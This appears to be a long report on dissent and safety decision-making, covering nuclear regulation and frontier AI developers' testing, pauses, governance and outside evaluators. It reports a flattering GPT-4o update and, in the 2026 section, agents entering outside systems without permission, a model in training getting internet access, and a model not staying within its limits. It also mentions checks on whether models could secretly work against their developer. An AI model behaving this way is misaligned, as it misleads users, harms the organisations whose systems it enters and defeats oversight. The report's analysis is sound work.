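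The NRC noticed the fear sooner at Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. After receiving complaints, its inspectors interviewed control room operators. In March 2016 the NRC told TVA in a chilled work environment letter that operators feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, and that people outside the control room were exerting undue influence over decisions that belonged to the licensed operators. The operators had the legal authority to refuse, but some doubted that they could use it without reprisal.

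TVA studied the causes, but consultants hired by its inspector general found the study inadequate. TVA had already agreed in 2009 to an NRC order requiring it to review proposed disciplinary actions in advance, in case they punished someone for raising a concern or appeared to. In 2017 the NRC found that TVA had not properly followed that order and issued another, which added training and independent assessments of TVA's safety culture. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of more than $900,000 for violations connected with a start-up at Watts Bar in November 2015, including inaccurate information about the start-up.

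Inspectors found the problem at Watts Bar by asking the people who had to make the decisions. The 2016 letter came seven years after an order meant to prevent such fear. At Millstone, the NRC had required the plant to remove the fear before restarting, but it never set that condition at Watts Bar. The threat of lost production appears to be a stronger incentive than another round of training, although two plants are too few to prove it.

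### How far the NRC's own staff trust the system

The NRC expects plants to remove workers' fear of retaliation, but some of its own staff have the same fear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that only 68 per cent of staff in a 2015 survey said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of a colleague who had met a negative reaction in the past year after disagreeing about the agency's work. The group pointed out that the NRC had intervened at plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid.

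The other 32 per cent were not necessarily all afraid, since people with no opinion usually count among those who do not agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists also reported a more direct measure of fear. In 2015, 13 per cent of staff said they could not report a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal, a share that had risen every year since 2010. Yet the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013) found that results had improved significantly in 12 categories, so an agency's general morale can improve while its staff grow more nervous about reporting wrongdoing.

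The NRC and the Union of Concerned Scientists also disagree about how many NRC staff would be willing to file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The NRC's 2014 assessment reported that 15 per cent would be unwilling, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says that only 15 per cent would be willing. The NRC's version is more likely to be right, because the same assessment reported that most staff would use the process.

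In 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) surveyed staff who had filed differing professional opinions (DPOs). All those who replied felt that the agency had excluded them from work and passed them over for promotion, according to Utility Dive, which reported on an unredacted copy of the internal study. Only a handful of people can have answered, because staff file so few DPOs each year, and some may already have been in conflict with their managers. Still, other staff decide whether to file partly by watching what happens to those who do. An NRC spokesman said that an open working environment was critical to the agency's success and that the agency had commissioned the study to build trust.

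Harrison collected more than 400 complaints, in which dissenters mostly doubted that the process was effective, because they questioned the independence or quality of the reviews, while the managers who had to decide the cases mostly thought it took too much effort. Harrison called this difference the biggest challenge of his project. He recommended keeping the process open to everyone but spending less time on minor or repeated objections, and bringing in someone skilled at resolving conflict to help both sides.

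### Dissent under fixed deadlines

Since then the managers' complaint has had more influence. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make the effect of a dissent on the agency's schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. To enforce these deadlines, the order required the NRC to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants. It allowed extra time only when the applicant was at fault, so a dispute among the NRC's reviewers would not extend a deadline.

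On 6 March 2026 the NRC cut its targets for answering dissents. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), a differing professional opinion (DPO) should now take between 11 and 21 business days instead of 135. Even the longest target is less than a third of the time the panel alone used to have. A screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, and the NRC no longer reviews objections it has already answered. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days.

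Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many dissents were "not all that safety significant" and that the agency did not want to spend years on unimportant ones. Some of the changes should also help dissenters. Reviewers used to fit this work around their normal jobs, but now they do it full time until they finish. Dissenters can also get an answer while it still matters. An answer within 21 business days might have reached Pruett before Palo Verde's permission expired.

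The weakness is in the screening, because the two sides often disagree about how much a problem matters to safety. Before the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running, its managers believed there was no significant safety concern, but one dissenter said he had never agreed to that. If a screener shares the managers' view, a serious objection could get the shortest review. The 2023 directive warned that the process should not become "schedule-driven". King says the new targets will not make reviews less thorough, but two trials, both of non-concurrences chosen by the agency, are too few to show this. A fair test would compare how often reviewers uphold dissents before and after the change, which would require the NRC to record outcomes.

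King also told Nuclear News that staff used the formal procedures about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. Dissent can therefore explain little of the NRC's general slowness, although it could delay an important case. One recent non-concurrence was raised while staff were drafting a proposal for new criteria to decide which inspection findings at nuclear plants count as more than minor. An NRC paper to the commissioners noted that the non-concurrence had put forward an alternative view. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) shows that the commissioners approved the staff's proposal on 25 March.

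Supporters of the order say the NRC is getting faster without getting careless. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) notes that the agency approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. It also quotes a report by Congress's auditors, who found that most people they consulted were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. But the auditors thought it "too soon to assess" whether new working methods had made up for the loss of staff. Although a quick approval shows that the reforms save time, it is weak evidence of whether a reviewer with doubts would have spoken up.

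The order's critics worry most about the people left to do the reviews. The NRC's workforce fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to the same auditors. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior experts. A DPO panel needs experts who did not work on the disputed decision, and a smaller agency may have few of them in a specialised field.

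Critics also fear that political pressure will discourage dissent. In June 2025 the White House dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, press reports then quoted an official from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, as expecting the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactors that the Department of Energy had already approved. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told the Senate in May 2026 that there would be no rubber-stamping. Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government, and that its independence from the industry matters more.

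Some supporters of nuclear power share the concern. *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes the nuclear consultant Mark Nelson, who feared that weakening the NRC would expose new plants to endless lawsuits. Dissenters may also be losing an outside audience. The NRC's 2023 directive let them discuss open cases, sometimes in public, at meetings of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts. The agency narrowed that committee's role in November 2026, according to *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

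### Appointing someone to disagree

If staff are afraid to dissent, an organisation could appoint someone to do it. A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred option whatever their own view, and nobody can reasonably punish them for doing an assigned job. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Keith Brown and John Rogers, tested whether an appointed devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement.

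One study compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue for that view. In the second kind of group, members either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the groups with an advocate. Even an advocate who agreed with the assigned position had less effect than a sincere dissenter, apparently because everyone knew the advocate was playing a role.

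A related experiment that Nemeth and colleagues published the same year suggests why. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held. They may have treated the exercise as practice in defending that opinion. Someone who sincerely disagrees is harder to dismiss, because they will still disagree when the exercise ends.

These studies used short discussions among volunteers with nothing at stake, and they measured the quality of ideas, not of safety decisions. They also do not show that appointed critics are useless. Charles Schwenk's 1990 analysis of earlier experiments found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

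Before the Challenger call, Boisjoly had handled the sooty joints and warned his managers for months, and he believed that people might die. A critic appointed that evening might have asked to see data from the flights without O-ring damage, but would have had only the charts that Thiokol sent to NASA.

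## Schedule and financial pressure at frontier AI developers

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident could question the people who had been on the call between Thiokol and NASA. No official inquiry has yet published comparable findings about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evidence of pressure on their safety decisions comes from current and former employees, many of them anonymous, and from the companies' own statements. The companies mostly deny that a decision was unsafe, but they seldom deny that they were in a hurry.

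### Testing against a launch date

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later, three employees anonymously told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the launch date. According to Futurism's summary of the report, OpenAI squeezed the tests into a single week. One person said that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

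An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Ayag reports in the news site Rappler that the company had arranged for human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A member of OpenAI's testing team told the Post that dry runs had left them enough time to finish, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to do it again.

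Nobody in this dispute denies that the launch date determined how long the tests could take. The party suggests that OpenAI expected the tests to confirm a decision it had already made, much as the Nimrod team expected its safety case to do. But OpenAI could easily have cancelled the party, and none of these accounts describes a bad test result that it ignored.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, resigned in the same month. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they did not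 yet know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

Leike is a more credible source than an anonymous critic because he criticised the company under his own name and had seen it from a senior post. But he complained mainly about resources, and the head of any research team is likely to think the team has too few.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time", with access for about three weeks before the release. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, OpenAI explained that it could now improve models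 more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Its experts would still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

Automation reasonably answers part of the criticism, since a computer can repeat known tests overnight, unaffected by fatigue or launch pressure. But it can only run tests that somebody has thought of. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI released an update with a fault that none of its tests covered.

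### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT started flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch.

In this kind of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

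Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It decided that a few testers' impressions did not justify holding back an update with good results, and launched it. OpenAI now calls that decision "the wrong call".

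OpenAI's testers were in a position similar to Boisjoly's when NASA asked him to quantify his concern and he could not. But he had identified the fault, while the testers were mostly worried about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. The pressure came from evidence that customers were pleased, which is harder to resist than a deadline because it looks like a measure of quality. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* nevertheless treats the missing test and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early.

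OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or flattery based on testers' judgement, even when user metrics look good. That would return some of the burden of proof to the people who want to launch. The company was also able to reverse the faulty release in about a day. Quick releases are easier to defend when faults appear gradually and the company can reverse them, and much harder to defend for a model that could do irreversible damage on its first day.

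### Competition in the rules

Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists the conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

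Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause. Its reasoning makes most sense for deliberate misuse, since refusing a criminal's request prevents little harm if a rival's unprotected model will already provide the same dangerous help. It makes much less sense for accidents, because one company's carelessness does not make another company's model safer. If two companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, about double the risk from one company alone.

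Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The July 2026 version still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

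*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. The company reasons that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it would fall behind, and less responsible companies might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy does add other obligations, including regular risk reports and external reviews.

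Critics objected less to this argument than to its timing. One critic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the old policy could have said so. Space shuttle engineers needed a waiver to fly with a joint that did not meet the rules, whereas a developer that writes its own rules can change the requirement before it needs a waiver.

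The argument also relies on Anthropic's belief that it is more responsible than its rivals. Some rivals presumably believe the same about themselves, and if every company reasons this way, none will pause. The remaining promise may seldom apply, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the policy's favour, a company that would break an unconditional promise under pressure does better to say so in advance, so that governments do not rely on the promise.

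### What the companies owe and have promised

These companies need to grow as well as stay ahead of their competitors. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later reorganised so it could raise tens of billions of dollars, as Axios noted when Leike left. Anthropic's finances are better documented because it had to publish them when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. The SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the SpaceX payments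 would take more than half of it.

Anthropic's computing bills are mostly fixed, while its customers pay according to how much they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. If Anthropic delays a model, it may lose sales while still paying for the computers, though it can use them for other work.

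The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it is not short of money for now. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the notes it had issued to investors rose in value along with the company. The pressure comes from having to grow fast enough to use what it has already agreed to buy.

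In thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to develop better AI, and that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and list remote dangers beside likely ones. The warning shows that Anthropic recognises how a test might be cut short, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

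Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The company will now face the kind of profit forecasts that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. But its founders kept just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, which should make it easier for them to disappoint investors.

### Decisions to stop in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed another company's systems without permission during a test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra*, gives the length of the pause. Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems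 during tests, and described its own pause in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Agents reached outside systems |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training | Several weeks | Models reached outside systems |
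| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Researchers' safety concerns |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI ended its September training pause after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI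 launched an update despite its testers' doubts.

In 2024 staff complained that the tests were too short, and in 2025 the testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. By the summer of 2026 the companies had records of what their models had done, and outsiders knew about it. Starliner's failed thrusters also provided concrete evidence in the argument at NASA.

The companies may also have had less to lose by stopping. Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents, Google only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, so no rival could easily claim to be the safe alternative. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, because it may do so inside a customer's systems. Hausman's reactor owners had a similar reason to fix faults that would interrupt production. All but one of the training pauses lasted a few weeks at most, and the companies stopped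 only some of their work.

Anthropic's November delay in training its latest model is notable because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Amodei (2026) announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) than it then had. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time.

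METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. If Anthropic's lead is as short as Amodei says, the company did more than its February policy required.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, but the evidence is thin. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says that Amodei published the essay on Monday night. If so, trading had already closed and the rise had some other cause. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion 11 days earlier, so it could afford a delay better than at almost any other time.

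### Why the companies say they cannot slow down alone

In June 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic argued that one company stopping would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Felstead (2026) pointed out that such an agreement might break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

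On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, because the other two depend on other companies and governments.

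Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a well-known problem in game theory. In this invented version, each number is what a company gains:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down does little unless somebody can punish a company for breaking it.

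But a company that really fears a catastrophe might value racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4, because it could cause the disaster itself. It would then prefer to slow down if it were sure that its rival would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the other company's actions, which outside evaluators could supply, may be enough to solve it. The long list of signatures suggests that many people at these companies see their situation this way. Amodei evidently does not trust every developer to see it this way, since he wrote in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

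He proposed a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until their developers had improved safety to match. The law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait, which resembles a hold point at a nuclear plant. Altman and Brockman replied within hours with a plan that would require developers to show they had dealt with the risks at one capability level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that they did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

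Saying that it cannot slow down alone is convenient for a company that does not want to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has instead accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Neither suspicion explains why so many employees of rival companies signed the same statement, though signing is much easier than stopping. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

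Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can slow down a little on its own. A longer slowdown would depend on companies checking on each other, which they cannot yet do well. If the date in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) is right, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, about three weeks before announcing it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

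## Who can stop a release or a training run at an AI developer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause, how much work to stop and when to restart. Whether they would pause if they had more to lose by pausing depends partly on who in each company has the power to decide, and on whether anyone outside can overrule that decision.

To compare the companies, it helps to ask who sets the safety limit, who measures a model against it, who may waive it, whom that person answers to, and whether the company records and discloses the waiver. At NASA, a programme manager who wants a waiver must ask a technical authority with its own chain of command, so people with different interests share these responsibilities. At AI developers, most of the responsibilities rest with the same few executives or people who report to them.

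### What the companies' own rules provide

The information on OpenAI comes from its 2025 and 2026 documents, and the information on the other companies comes from the safety frameworks they had in 2025. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

| | Who sets the limit | Who measures | Who may waive it | Whom they answer to | Recorded and disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the thresholds | OpenAI's staff | The leadership, after advice from the group | The board, whose safety committee can delay a release | OpenAI records its reasons and must announce any lowering of safeguards to match a rival |
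| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Anthropic publishes changes to its policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's staff | Internal councils of senior staff | Google's management | Google aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not reduced |
| Meta | Meta | Meta's staff | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes | No clear commitment |
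| xAI | xAI | xAI's staff | Unclear, though each risk has an "owner" | Elon Musk | No clear commitment |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Most of the frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

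Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored companies on what they promise, so a careful company with little documentation would do badly. They also calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, the highest of the four categories. Most companies could therefore make their decision rights much clearer by adopting practices their rivals already have.

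### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the main safety role to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from several parts of the company. The group reads the test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Unlike NASA's technical authority, which can withhold a waiver, the group can only advise.

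The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible in most cases, but it makes the reviewers partly responsible for the schedule. The NRC's staff were similarly trying to avoid unnecessary burdens on plant owners when they let Davis-Besse keep running.

In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed it to restructure. The concession the group considers most important requires directors to consider only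 the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions on safety and security.

On paper this goes further than Appendix B, which requires only "sufficient" independence from cost and schedule. OpenAI also made the promise to two state governments, so the promise is harder to drop than a rule in its own framework. But directors depend on managers to bring them problems, as NASA's leaders did during the Starliner flight. The power OpenAI described in 2025 also covers releases, but the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

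The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that the hacking ability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level. It kept many Astra projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing the model to selected customers that week.

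A limit written in advance slowed the work, which the O-ring launch constraint at NASA did not do. But OpenAI had not specified in 2025 what safeguards at the Critical level would have to achieve, and in August it was rewriting the whole framework. It was therefore still setting the standard when the model that had to meet it was nearly ready.

OpenAI does better on keeping records. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, commits it to documenting why it accepts a model's remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate its reasons. Thiokol never wrote such conditions for its damaged O-rings. If it had accepted the damage only at temperatures in which the shuttle had already flown, the acceptance would no longer have applied once cold weather was forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, and no debate would have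 been needed.

OpenAI also promises to publish significant changes to this framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic comes closest to making one person responsible. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent on that criterion and gave no other company more than 25 per cent. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy and, in 2025, decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were adequate. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Colleagues are unlikely to ignore someone so senior, but he also helped to lead the research that the policy might slow down.

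Anthropic is also unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. It set up the trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trust can therefore influence who supervises the chief executive, but it does not approve individual models.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils consider difficult cases and the company may put development on hold. Under Meta's, the company must stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce. In both companies, the people who apply these rules report to the executives who want the model. Meta and xAI each have one man at the top who controls the company, so nobody inside can overrule him.

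### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies was meant to make up for some of this. On 15 October Anthropic brought in six people from METR, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or, normally, the models' design. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks too much was cut.

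OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
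| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Not announced | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

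OpenAI describes these as a first phase that fulfils its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. thezvi thinks they fall well short of the access Altman promised on 12 September, when he agreed to match Anthropic. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An outsider would need that check most to answer the five questions, because nobody outside a company sees how it uses its written decision procedures.

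Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

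Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer if they have other significant business with it.

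Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners governments place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can act on the findings, whereas METR can only publish them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says six people are too few to audit a company like Anthropic and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

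Even so, six people with their own access can check what managers tell them, whereas the NRC had to judge the Davis-Besse nuclear plant partly on photographs and false statements from its owner.

### Which outside rules bind

Some of the outside checks are laws and some are promises:

| Measure | Binding? | What it asks of developers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | To monitor their models and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 |
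| European code of practice | Only on companies that sign it | To give the European Union's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria | 2025 |
| European AI Act | Yes | To assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable models | 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | To publish a safety framework and follow it | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | To publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2027 |
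| Illinois's audit law | Yes | To undergo outside audits | 2028 |

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI's successor SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September. The Accord signalled that there would be no federal regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the Accord left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and who they would report to.

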